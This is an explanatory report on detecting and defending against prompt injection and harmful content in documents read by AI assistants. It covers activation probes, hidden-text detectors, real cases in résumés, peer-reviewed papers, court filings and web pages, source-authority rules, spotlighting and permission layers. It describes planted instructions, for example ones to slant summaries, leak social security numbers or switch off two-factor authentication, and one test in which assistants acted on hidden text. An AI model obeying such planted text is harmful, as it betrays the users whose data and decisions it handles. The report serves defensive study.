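The plain average fails for the same reason that guard models miss a harmful paragraph in a long report. Suppose every token in a 300-token passage of the supplier's 20,000-token report scores 1, and every other token scores 0. The average for the report is 0.015, close to the score of a harmless file, but the highest average over a 300-token stretch is still 1.

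Taking the highest score risks false alarms, because a longer document offers more chances for harmless text to score high. The last design in the table caught every long attack but flagged four out of five harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose the design that flags a high average score over a short stretch of text, so that one stray token cannot trigger it. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

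No probe was best at everything. The chosen probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a longer narrative, about twice the rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. The researchers had also set the probes to avoid false alarms on ordinary traffic, counting each one as ten times worse than a missed attack. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than with either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since used the findings to put probes into Gemini.

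Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other classifiers because attackers can manipulate a model's words more easily than its internal states. But Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

The meaning of a high probe score is also unclear. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) used language models to generate pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, such as spreading malware and analysing it after a break-in. Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand and kept those that met the criteria. Schwarz also trained probes for five models on ordinary collections of harmful and harmless requests, and the probes separated the two almost perfectly. On the 70 main pairs, with the same settings, the probes detected 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the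 legitimate ones.

Those probes had mostly learned to recognise dangerous subjects. They are therefore useful for deciding what to examine more closely, which is how Anthropic uses its probe, but they are a poor basis for refusing outright, especially when the user is a moderator, a court or a security team. Better training may help, since Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs and found that the three models tested contained enough information to tell the requests apart.

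A probe also works only for the model it was trained on. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared probes for four families of models and found that the signal for harmful answers pointed in an almost completely different direction in each. A developer who changes models therefore needs a new probe. Developers who rent a model over the internet usually cannot see its internal states, so they have to rely on whatever probes the provider runs.

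For those who run their own models, *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that starts a fresh probe for each request, which can then continue, flag the text or stop the model. Most of the delay can come from the system around the probe. *PGuard* (2026) warns that pausing at the wrong moment to collect a score can hold up a whole group of requests and take far longer than running the probe.

Probes have not yet been tested on document work. *Prompted to Discriminate* treats their use on tool results, tables and code as conjecture, and Kramár and colleagues studied only inputs. A model's internal state may differ between translating a harmful letter and answering a harmful question. Refusals vary with the task, at least in Llama 3.1 8B, which is a reason to expect some difference.

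### Harm spread over several documents

All these checks can fail when the harm depends on more than one document. Suppose one file at the props company names an employee who reported a theft, and another lists the staff's home addresses. Both are ordinary business records. If someone asks the assistant where the person who reported the theft lives, the answer combines the two. A classifier that reads the request, both files and the answer may detect the harm, but if the two facts come out in separate conversations, each exchange looks routine.

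The closest evidence comes from conversations that become harmful over several messages. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose missed 26.3% of these attacks, compared with 8.6% of short ones, even though its training included such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5%. Another probe missed only 5.4% but flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. In all these tests the detector received the whole conversation, which is easier than connecting files that an assistant opened on different days.

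To connect the two files, a system would have to remember what it had read. Keeping the full text would create a store of sensitive material, which careful developers try to avoid. Keeping only labels, such as "contains home addresses", would protect privacy better but lose the name that links the files.

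## How is hidden text in a file found, and how common is it?

The checks described so far work on text already extracted from a file. Extraction usually keeps the words but discards their appearance, so a filter cannot tell a visible sentence from a hidden one. A detector has to examine the original file to find hidden text.

### Why a page and its extracted text can differ

A PDF is a set of instructions for drawing a page. It stores text objects, images and shapes, along with their fonts, colours and positions. Extraction software collects the characters in the text objects, usually without checking whether a reader could see them on the page. Similarly, a web page's source code can contain text that the browser doesn't display.

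Hidden text alone is weak evidence of an attack because it is often useful. A searchable scan, for example, contains a picture of the page and an invisible layer of text that lets people search and copy the words.

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes a small test in which Claude and Codex were each asked to prepare a worked answer sheet for two versions of an algebra quiz. The versions looked identical on the page, but one had a sixth problem that existed only in its extractable text. Both assistants solved the sixth problem and noted that it did not appear in the printed quiz. Neither answered another hidden request to identify itself. Howard recorded only one run per assistant for each version, so the test gives no failure rate, but it shows that a model can flag hidden text and still act on it.

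### Comparing what people see with what software reads

The main way to find hidden text is to compare the words that software extracts from a file with the words a person would see. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that does this for PDFs and web pages. People keep inventing ways to hide text, so Murray wanted a test that did not depend on the method. However the text is hidden, the file contains words that are missing from the visible page.

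PhantomLint uses what Murray calls a character-recognition consistency test:

1. It divides the document into small blocks of text whose position on the page it can calculate.
2. It compares each block with a short list of phrases typical of hidden prompts, matching by meaning as well as exact wording, and skips blocks that contain nothing similar.
3. For each suspicious block, it makes an image of the smallest area of the page that the block occupies.
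4. Character-recognition software reads the image, which gives the words that a person could see there.
5. PhantomLint lists the words that are in the file but not in the image. If they overlap with the suspicious phrase, it reports hidden text.

Suppose the supplier's report contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to praise the supplier. The instruction would appear in the extracted text, but the image of that area would be blank, so none of the instruction's words would match.

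The small area in the third step matters for documents that discuss prompt injection, such as Murray's own paper, which quotes many such prompts in plain view. If the tool compared a whole page at once, a visible quotation could mask a hidden copy of the same words.

Murray tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents:

| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Files that Murray made with hidden prompts | 26 | Found all 26 |
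| Real documents with a hidden prompt | 113 | Found all 113 |
| Real documents with a visible prompt | 6 | No flags |
| Papers accepted by the machine learning conference ICML in 2025 | 3,257 | 3 flags, all false |

Three false flags in 3,257 papers is a false alarm rate of about 0.09%. In all three cases, the character-recognition software misread visible text near a suspicious phrase. Two of the papers contained letters outside the English alphabet, and the third had a passage in very small print. ICML papers are in English, so the rate could be higher for documents such as the Turkish theatre's letter.

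PhantomLint's perfect detection rate on real documents shows that it can tell when a familiar prompt is hidden, but is weak evidence about how well it detects hidden text with other content. Murray found most of the documents by searching the web for phrases known from hidden prompts, and PhantomLint's second step checks for much the same phrases. The rate also counts a document as detected even if the tool flagged only part of the prompt.

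Murray chose the conference papers because ICML's organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, yet PhantomLint found none. Authors may have removed the prompts before Murray downloaded the papers, or the tool may have missed them.

PhantomLint averaged 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop, or about 62 hours for the whole conference. This speed is acceptable for organisers who have weeks to check submissions, but slow for an employee waiting for a summary. PhantomLint would take longer if it ran character recognition on every block instead of only the suspicious ones.

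### A benchmark with controls

In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) argue that developers should inspect a PDF before converting it to plain text, because the conversion discards evidence of whether text is visible and where it is placed. To test detectors that do this, they generated 29,322 PDFs from 4,983 one-page invoices, memos, forms, notices, handouts and syllabuses, which were built from fourteen templates. Hidden instructions were placed in 9,774 of the PDFs, and the other 19,548 were harmless.

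A detector trained on generated files can score well by recognising traces of the program that made them. CrackedPDFs therefore pairs injected files with harmless variants of the same base document, which makes those traces less useful. It also keeps all versions of a document together in either the training set or the test set, so a detector cannot memorise a document in training and recognise it in the test.

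The test set had 973 injected files and 1,946 harmless ones. These scores, out of 100, combine the detection rate with the share of flags that were correct:

| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| Word-frequency model, reading extracted text only | 100.0 |
| Combined detector, reading file structure and cleaned text | 96.0 |
| Structure-only model (XGBoost) | 65.1 |
| Fixed rules | 62.3 |
| Structure-only model (logistic regression) | 50.2 |
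| PromptGuard, reading extracted text only | 39.0 |

Thienpreecha and Subramanian discounted the word-frequency model's perfect score because they found that the model relied partly on markers and stock phrases their own generator had put in the files. Real attackers have no reason to include these, so the model would probably do much worse outside the benchmark. The researchers had already removed the known markers for the combined detector.

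They also retrained the detectors on randomly shuffled labels. The combined detector's score fell to 50, and it ranked injected files above harmless ones no more often than chance. This is expected if the detector had learned something real from the correct labels.

PromptGuard, Meta's small classifier for injections and jailbreaks, caught only a quarter of the injected files. The combined detector caught 971 of the 973 injected files (99.8%) and wrongly flagged 78 harmless files, a false alarm rate of 4.0%. In a separate comparison of the injected files with their 973 harmless matched variants, it classified 95.9% of the files correctly. These figures imply that nearly all its false alarms were on the matched variants, about 8% of which it flagged, rather than on the other kind of harmless file.

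CrackedPDFs has no scanned pages, documents collected from real use, or attackers who change their approach after studying the detector. Scans are an important gap because their words are stored as pixels, so the file's structure provides less evidence and character-recognition errors add noise. When the researchers kept whole families of attack out of the training data, the detector still did well on several but had trouble with others. In one family, it scored the injected file higher than its harmless partner in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

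The hidden text in CrackedPDFs consists of instructions, such as orders to leak data or slant a summary. Real files mostly contain something else.

### Nearly 200,000 real résumés

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ, which had removed personal details from them. Of these, 83,277 came from a candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

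The researchers built two detectors, both using GPT-5. The rule-based detector first checks whether each piece of text would be visible, for example by measuring its size and contrast with the background. About 2% of résumés contain text that fails these checks. GPT-5 then reads only that text and judges whether somebody was trying to manipulate the screening or the file had a harmless fault.

The image-comparison detector gives GPT-5 pictures of every page and the full extracted text. The model reports any text missing from the pictures and judges whether the difference looks deliberate. The detector makes the same comparison as PhantomLint, but it covers the whole document and does not start from a list of suspicious phrases.

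Both detectors returned results for 62,029 of the candidate-matching résumés. Most of the others dropped out because the image-comparison detector ran out of time, usually on unusually long files. People then checked a sample of the results:

| Which detector flagged the résumé | Résumés | Checked by people | Confirmed as manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
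| Image comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these checks, Zhang and colleagues estimate that 86.1% of the rule-based detector's flags were correct, compared with 92.7% of the image-comparison detector's. The rule-based detector's mistakes included flagging decorative text and fragments of watermarks. The image-comparison detector sometimes flagged plainly visible text as missing from the page.

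Based on the same figures, the two detectors together appear to have found about 724 manipulated résumés. The rule-based detector caught 94% of these and image comparison caught 77%. The true detection rates would be lower if both detectors missed some of the same files.

The rule-based detector was also faster and cheaper, taking 1.35 seconds and costing a hundredth of a cent per résumé, compared with about 25 seconds and 1.3 cents for image comparison. For the whole collection, the cost was roughly $20 instead of $2,680. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the rule-based detector to measure how common hidden text was.

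It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. The rate was 1.19% in the candidate-matching data and 0.91% in the applicant-tracking data. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, but the true rate could be lower or higher. If 86.1% of the flags were correct throughout the data, about 1,750 of the flagged résumés, or 0.9% of the total, contained hidden manipulation. A check of only 100 unflagged résumés cannot rule out many missed cases. Even if 3% of unflagged résumés contained hidden manipulation, a sample of that size would have about a one in twenty chance of including none of them.

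The trend is also less clear than the study's summary suggests. The summary describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. In the applicant-tracking data, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. The rate in the candidate-matching data also fell, from about 1.5% to 1.0%. But hireEZ received so many more résumés that the estimated monthly number with hidden text kept growing.

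Hidden text appeared in résumés across industries and levels of experience. Technology had the most cases because it had the most applicants, but its rate was close to average. Applicants with doctorates had the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only twelve flagged résumés. Zhang and colleagues warn employers against using such differences to prejudge applicants.

The study has no information about who got an interview, so it cannot show whether hidden text helped anyone. All the résumés also came through one company, although the two collections gave similar rates.

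### Why detectors that look for commands miss most of these résumés

In 90.5% of the flagged candidate-matching résumés and 95.7% of the others, the hidden text was data with no instructions, most often a list of skills. Some applicants hid work experience or qualifications, and others copied the requirements from a job advertisement.

Applicants were already hiding keywords in résumés in 2019, before language models became common in recruitment. Older screening software searched for keywords, so a hidden list could increase the number of matches. Hidden keywords may still work when a language model does the screening, because many systems first extract skills and experience into separate fields. That step might remove an instruction to the model, but it would put a false skill in the skills field with the real ones.

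Zhang and colleagues count both kinds of hidden text, with and without an instruction, as prompt injection. Only about 140 of their cases, or roughly one résumé in 1,400, meet a narrower definition that requires an instruction. Both kinds can mislead an employer, but they need different detectors.

A hidden instruction in a résumé can stand out by its wording, since genuine résumés rarely tell a computer how to rate the applicant. But a hidden list of programming languages reads the same as a visible one. Only its invisibility is suspicious, and plain extracted text doesn't show which words were hidden, so even a perfect detector of commands would miss the list.

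To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave three general-purpose detectors the extracted text of 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. The counts below follow from the published rates:

| Detector | Injected résumés found, out of 100 | Clean résumés wrongly flagged, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 |
| DataSentinel | 87 | More than 9,000 |

DataSentinel found most of the injected résumés only because it flagged almost everything. The study's own detectors cannot be compared fairly on this set, because the 100 injected résumés were ones that both had already flagged. It is still clear that the general-purpose detectors failed.

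PhantomLint would probably also miss most hidden skill lists, since it skips text that does not resemble a prompt. Without this filter, it could find them, but it would also report many harmless differences, such as the text layer of a scan or a misread name. The rule-based résumé detector deals with this by first checking whether text is invisible and then checking its content.

### What happens when only 1% of files are injected

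Suppose an employer receives 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contain hidden text meant to influence the screening. That is ten times the share of harmful files in the earlier example of 10,000 documents. With the same detector (a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate), the employer would get:

- Correct flags: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- False flags: 0.01 × 9,900 = 99

The detector flags 189 résumés, but only 48% of the flags are correct, so an employer who rejected every flagged applicant would reject more honest applicants than dishonest ones.

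Improving the detection rate would help very little, because a detector that caught all 100 injected résumés would still produce 99 false flags. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the false flags to about ten. The combined detector from CrackedPDFs, with a false alarm rate of 4.0%, would produce almost 400.

The rule-based résumé detector did better than the detector in this example. It raised an estimated 110 false flags among about 61,300 clean résumés, a false alarm rate of 0.18%. At that rate, this employer would get about 18 false flags. A person could check that many, especially since the detector shows the suspicious passage, which lets the reviewer see whether it is an invented qualification or part of a watermark.

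An employer could also avoid judging intent by screening only the text that appears on the page. A hidden skill list would then have no effect, and an applicant whose template left stray text in the file would not be penalized. This approach requires reliable character recognition, since a misread qualification could hurt an honest applicant.

### Hidden prompts in scientific papers

In peer review, researchers assess each other's papers before a journal or conference accepts them. Some reviewers now give this work to language models, and some authors have hidden prompts in their papers to try to influence the reviews. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, catalogued hidden prompts in papers posted online, 18 of them by Murray's count. Most were requests for a favourable review. Others were instructions to recommend acceptance, or lists of strengths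 to praise.

In 2025, ICML's organisers condemned hidden prompts that seek favourable reviews as an attempt to subvert peer review (quoted in Willison, 2025). They considered the prompts misconduct even though ICML had forbidden reviewers to write their reviews with language models, which meant the prompts should have affected nobody. They compared this to bribery, where offering a bribe is misconduct even if the reviewer is not supposed to take it.

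The same statement allowed hidden prompts meant to detect reviewers who use language models. In one preprint, Murray found a hidden instruction for the model to include a recognisable phrase in its review. The phrase could expose a reviewer who pasted the paper into an assistant and submitted the result.

ICML adopted this approach the following year. A team led by the conference organiser Shah put hidden prompts into every submitted paper, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Shah, Gorman and Kamath, 2026) reports that 398 reviewers, who were reviewing as part of submitting their own papers, had broken rules on language models that they had agreed to. ICML rejected 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions, regardless of quality.

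Shah told The Transmitter that the method is workable and that researchers overwhelmingly supported it. Atito, one of the critics, called it a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers and doesn't address the larger problems of peer review.

The policy also complicates detection, because a hidden-text detector should flag every paper that ICML 2026 sent to reviewers, and in nearly every case the author would have done nothing wrong. To decide whether hidden text is misconduct, an investigator needs to know who added it and why. Comparing the reviewer's copy with the author's original upload would show who added it.

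### Hidden prompts in court filings

In July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit filed a motion with hidden instructions to any AI model that read it. Berman (2026) recounts from the decision, in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, that the instructions were to favour the plaintiff's position and help reverse a clerk's earlier ruling against him.

The judge found the hidden instructions without a detector. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), written by a lawyer who drew attention to the case, explains that the judge noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the filings on paper. According to Koebler's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026), the court did not use AI to process documents, so the instructions could not have influenced its ruling. But opposing lawyers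 often use AI to read incoming documents and could have received a slanted summary.

The plaintiff said that he had been auditing the court's systems. He also hid jokes in filings he made after the judge had warned him about concealed text. On 6 August, the judge took away his right to file electronically but let him continue the case on paper. The judge wrote in the decision that a filing's integrity depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". That reasoning applies to any hidden text, even if it contains no instruction or no model obeyed it.

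The judge found no earlier American decision on such conduct and looked to a Brazilian labour court case. That court's own AI had flagged hidden text with a request for only superficial legal scrutiny, and the lawyers responsible were fined about $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel, who warned in 2025 that an assistant summarising a brief reads its full text layer. One side could give the court's software directions that neither the judge nor the other side would see. Two known cases are too few to show how often this happens. People discovered the Connecticut text because it left an obvious gap in the layout, and a similar passage without one might have gone unnoticed on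 paper.

### How common are hidden instructions on the web?

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases associated with prompt injection. They found 27,860 matches and, after checking the context, confirmed 12,075 as real injections, on 9,676 pages. The other matches, more than half of the total, were harmless, for example phrases in tutorials or news articles about prompt injection.

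The confirmed cases amount to about one page in 124,000, compared with roughly one in 1,400 résumés containing hidden instructions. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but a large gap is plausible, since an applicant has an obvious reason to influence a screening system and most website owners do not. The web search relied on known English phrases, so it missed instructions with unfamiliar wording or in other languages. It also could not find the kind of hidden data that dominates in résumés.

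Two more sources brought the total to 15,387 injections across 2,042 sites. About 87% were invisible to visitors, mostly because they were in parts of the page that browsers never display. A few standard formulas accounted for nearly all of them.

Many of the people who hid instructions were defending their own sites. Khodayari and colleagues classified 4,093 injections as attempts to protect personal information or copyrighted material, and 3,096 as attempts to identify bots. The largest group, 8,894, were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. Another 1,521 promoted a product, person or source, including 48 that promoted job candidates. Only 13 were meant to steal data. Counting all of these as attacks on users would greatly exaggerate the danger, although a user whose assistant produces nonsense still loses a useful answer.

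The researchers started with pages that contained an injection in October 2025. Of those with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. Because the sample left out pages whose injections had already been removed, this figure is not the share of injections that survive for a year. By January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements had disappeared.

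Models seldom obeyed the hidden instructions. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, and supplied each page in four forms. The models followed the hidden instruction in 3.9% of trials with plain text and 1.1% with the page's HTML code, which preserves signs that text is hidden. This supports the argument in CrackedPDFs that flattening a document discards useful evidence. However, errors may explain part of the difference, since a fifth of the HTML trials ended in them, mainly because the pages were too long for some models.

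Google also searched Common Crawl and had the same difficulty with harmless matches. It used Gemini to judge the context of suspicious phrases, and people then checked the results. Most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to keep AI agents away. The malicious ones were mostly crude. Their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands.

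## How can a system tell instructions in a document from its content?

A planted instruction does not have to be hidden. If nobody opens the supplier's report before the assistant summarises it, the instruction can be in ordinary black type on page six. A detector that compares the visible page with the extracted text will find no difference, so the system has to judge the sentence by its meaning.

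Instructions are hard to tell from content because ordinary documents often contain commands. A coffee machine manual has a warning to unplug the machine before cleaning it, a tax form has directions on which boxes to leave blank, and a paper on prompt injection may quote twenty attacks in full. A user who asks for a summary of the manual wants the warning included, while a user who asks the system to fill in the tax form wants it to follow the directions. To decide whether to follow a command, the system needs to know what the user asked for and where the command came from, as well as its wording.

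### Text in a document has no authority of its own

OpenAI and Anthropic start from the same rule. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec ranks instructions by source. The spec's own fixed rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the developer, the user, and defaults that context can override. Below these, the "No Authority" level covers tool results and quoted or untrusted text. Attachments and images also have no authority by default.

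OpenAI's rule is stricter than giving documents the lowest rank. A ranking helps when instructions conflict, but many planted instructions don't conflict with anything. For example, an instruction in the supplier's report to mention the supplier's awards is compatible with the employee's request for a summary. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should not weigh that instruction against the request at all, because the employee never gave the attachment any authority.

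Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, reaches the same result by listing the parties Claude acts for. These "principals" are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Documents, search results and tool results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should consider them when deciding how to do what its principals want.

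Information can still matter to the task. For example, if the email asks for a signed contract by Friday, a summary should include that deadline.

Anthropic also applies the rule to other copies of Claude. When one Claude directs several others, it receives their reports as conversational inputs. A planted instruction should therefore gain no authority when another model includes it in a summary, which matters in pipelines that produce a lot of intermediate text.

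Users can give a document some authority. When a programmer asks a coding assistant to add a feature, OpenAI expects the assistant to follow the project's README file and relevant comments in the code. It should follow instructions that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk, and ignore those unrelated to the task. If the user may have intended an instruction but it could have serious side effects, the assistant should ask the user. Otherwise it should make its best guess and tell the user prominently that it did so. Trust also depends on where the file is. An instruction file in the project folder deserves more trust than a text file among the downloads, and a random web page deserves none.

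The user or developer can also give a document authority for one purpose only. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer asks the assistant to adapt its style to a customer's communication preferences, which include a closing phrase and a demand for shipping discounts. The assistant should use the phrase but refuse the discount. In another example, a user asks the assistant to carry out the security updates listed on a company wiki page, but an attacker has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The assistant should stop and ask, even though the user told it to follow the page, because an IT department is unlikely to want this change.

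OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the ranking of sources remains "fundamentally unchanged", and the new list of risks has a separate category for manipulation by third parties. The rule that documents have no authority has therefore probably survived. OpenAI did lower its rule on controlling side effects from the top level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) also reports a new section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools.

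Both companies describe how they want their models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company usually aims for behaviour up to three months ahead, and training can lag behind the text or have unintended effects. Developers therefore also need ways to help the model apply the rule and to limit the damage when it fails.

### Marking and separating untrusted text

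A model can apply the rule only if it can tell where the document begins and ends. OpenAI advises developers to put outside text in a block labelled as untrusted if the interface offers one, and otherwise in a structured format such as JSON or XML. These formats require escaping, or replacing characters in the text that would otherwise end the block early. OpenAI warns that without such formatting, the assistant may find it extremely difficult to tell planted instructions from the developer's own.

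People who paste text into a chat rarely mark where it begins and ends. In an example from OpenAI, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for an email to the team about it. The pasted text ends with an instruction to search the user's mailbox for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The assistant should draft the email, point out the odd line, and ask whether the user meant it. To do this, it has to infer where the article ends. Panthi and colleagues found that every model they tested sometimes got such boundaries wrong, even without an attacker.

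Microsoft's spotlighting marks the document more heavily. The system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text. Microsoft describes three versions:

- **Delimiting** puts a randomised marker before and after the document. An attacker who can't predict the marker will find it hard to fake the end of the document.
- **Datamarking** adds a special symbol throughout the text, for example between the words.
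- **Encoding** converts the whole document into a standard code that the model can read, so that it looks nothing like the user's request.

Delimiting marks only the start and end of a document, so a sentence in the middle of the supplier's 20,000-token report is about 10,000 tokens from the nearest marker. Datamarking puts a marker beside every word to show where the text came from, but this makes the input longer. Encoding separates the report from the instructions most clearly, but the model has to decode the report as well as summarise it, and a weaker model may make mistakes.

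Hines and colleagues, who introduced spotlighting, reported that it cut the success rate of their test attacks on GPT models from more than 50% to below 2%, with little loss in the quality of the models' work. Microsoft still calls it a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out, since the model can disregard the marks.

A content filter that reads the prompt after encoding receives encoded text instead of the report, so the developer has to run the filter on the plain text first.

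Developers can also train the model to respect the ranking of sources. They give it documents with planted instructions and reward the answer it would have given without them. The training also has to include cases where the user wants the model to follow a document's instructions, since a coding assistant that ignored every README file would be of little use. So the model still has to use judgement after training, and a planted instruction that looks like a normal part of the job will be the hardest to reject.

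### How detectors look for planted instructions

A detector tries to find instructions in a document before they influence the model's answer. Microsoft trained its Prompt Shields classifier on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it as new ones appear. When Prompt Shields flags a prompt, the application has to block it or take another defensive action. The alerts can also go to the customer's security team, which can compare them with other signs of an attack. A single flagged email may be a mistake, but the team has more reason to investigate when emails from the same sender to forty employees are flagged.

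Zhang and colleagues describe several detectors that anyone can run. PromptGuard is a classifier trained on a large collection of attacks. PromptArmor uses a general reasoning model to check whether someone has tampered with the text. PromptLocate looks for the inserted passage so that the pipeline can remove it and process the rest. For a 60-page contract with one malicious line, this would be far more useful than rejecting the whole file.

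DataSentinel detects planted instructions by exploiting language models' tendency to follow them. It gives a detection model a small task with a known answer, followed by the document. If the document contains no instructions to the model, the model should return the expected answer. If it doesn't, something in the document has probably diverted it. DataSentinel trains the detection model against a simulated attacker to try to make it more sensitive to planted instructions while keeping false alarms low.

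In the résumé test, DataSentinel flagged almost everything, including résumés with no planted instructions. One possible explanation is that a long, dense résumé can by itself keep the detection model from doing its small task.

PromptArmor found only seven of the 100 résumés with hidden text in that test. It may still have found most of the ones with hidden instructions, because a typical sample of 100 would include only about ten of them. The published totals do not show whether it did, because they do not separate the two kinds of hidden text.

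The detectors also differ in speed. PromptGuard took 0.03 seconds per résumé, PromptArmor 0.79 and DataSentinel 1.14. PromptGuard would take five minutes to check 10,000 résumés one after another, and DataSentinel would take more than three hours. Either would be acceptable for an overnight job, but an agent that makes dozens of tool calls would soon feel slow if it waited a second for each check.

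TaskTracker, Microsoft's activation-based detector, compares the model's internal states after the user's request with those after the document. Ordinary content should leave the model's internal representation of its task much the same, while a planted instruction should shift it, so a small classifier checks for that shift. In its developers' tests, TaskTracker separated clean text from injected text almost perfectly, even for types of attack missing from the training data.

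In principle, this approach suits manuals and forms. The command to unplug the coffee machine is addressed to the owner, so it should not change the model's task. But like any activation probe, the approach works only for developers who can read the model's internal states.

### Harmless text that mentions instructions

On the clean résumés, PromptArmor and PromptGuard had false alarm rates of only about 0.05% and 0.06%. But résumés are an easy test, because applicants mostly describe themselves and rarely tell the reader to do anything. A harder test would use manuals, forms and meeting notes with lists of tasks, along with security articles that quote attacks.

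Two findings suggest that such text causes more trouble. More than half of the suspicious phrases that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were harmless, and in the Drupal case a warning against prompt injection apparently triggered Microsoft's filter. But the first finding comes from a phrase search and the second from a single bug report, so neither gives a false alarm rate for the detectors described above.

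A detector could check whether a sentence addresses a language model instead of a person. This check would not flag most manuals, but it would wrongly flag the files that software projects often include for coding assistants, and the guidance that some websites publish for AI summaries. These files can look just like injections, and the main difference is that the user wants the assistant to follow them. A detector cannot determine this from the file alone, so it also needs the user's request and, ideally, the file's location.

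A detector cannot assume that a polite or reasonable instruction is safe. "Please send the completed form to this address" is routine in a supplier's report, but dangerous if an attacker wrote the address. Because the wording is the same in both cases, checking the address against the company's records would help more than a better analysis of the sentence.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

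Microsoft assumes that some injections will get past its other defences. In a July 2025 account, the company says it designs its systems so that a successful injection does not harm the customer. It compares this to the protections in ordinary software that stop attackers from exploiting memory bugs. Where possible, it uses deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does.

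| Layer in Microsoft's defence | What it does | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and spotlighting | Make the model less likely to follow planted instructions | Nothing |
| Prompt Shields | Flags suspected injections | Nothing |
| Permissions and sensitivity labels | Keep chosen files away from the assistant | That the assistant cannot leak those files |
| Blocked images and links | Close known routes for sending data out through an answer | That those routes stay closed |
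| User approval | Leaves the final step to a person | That nothing happens without approval, though the user may approve a bad action |

Permissions matter because an assistant that follows an injected instruction acts with the user's access. If an employee can open 50,000 files, so can the employee's misled assistant. Microsoft lets companies label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising those that a data-protection policy covers. This also blocks legitimate summaries of those files, so a company has to decide which files justify the inconvenience.

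After an outside researcher reported a data leak through images, Microsoft blocked such leaks and then looked for other versions, including certain untrusted links. A link can leak data because a web address can carry text to whoever runs the site. In an example from the Model Spec, the assistant is checking whether a user qualifies for a tax credit. It finds a page that offers instant verification through an address containing the user's social security number and income. Just opening that address would send the data to the site, so the assistant should find the answer elsewhere.

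User approval covers actions that the software can't safely block. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Approval works poorly if the assistant asks too often, because people start clicking "yes" without reading. OpenAI gives this as a reason to agree on a scope in advance, including which tools the assistant may use, how much it may spend and when it must stop. The assistant can then work within that scope without interrupting the user, and a planted instruction to do anything outside it should fail.

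OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents that run continuously. Each agent has its own computer and can use only the apps that its user connects. The user can add custom rules, and a separate check runs before the agent acts. This separation is useful because a planted instruction may mislead the agent without misleading the checker. But if the checker is also a language model and reads the same document, the instruction might mislead both.

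OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* applies source-sink analysis, a method from traditional security, to ChatGPT. An attacker needs both a source, which is any way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. In the running example, the supplier's report is a source, and the assistant's ability to send email is a sink. A company that has to read suppliers' reports can't remove the source, but it can use an assistant without email access to read them.

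Google has described a similar combination of layers for Gemini in its Workspace office products: classifiers, removal of suspicious links, and user confirmation for risky actions.

### Tracking where data came from

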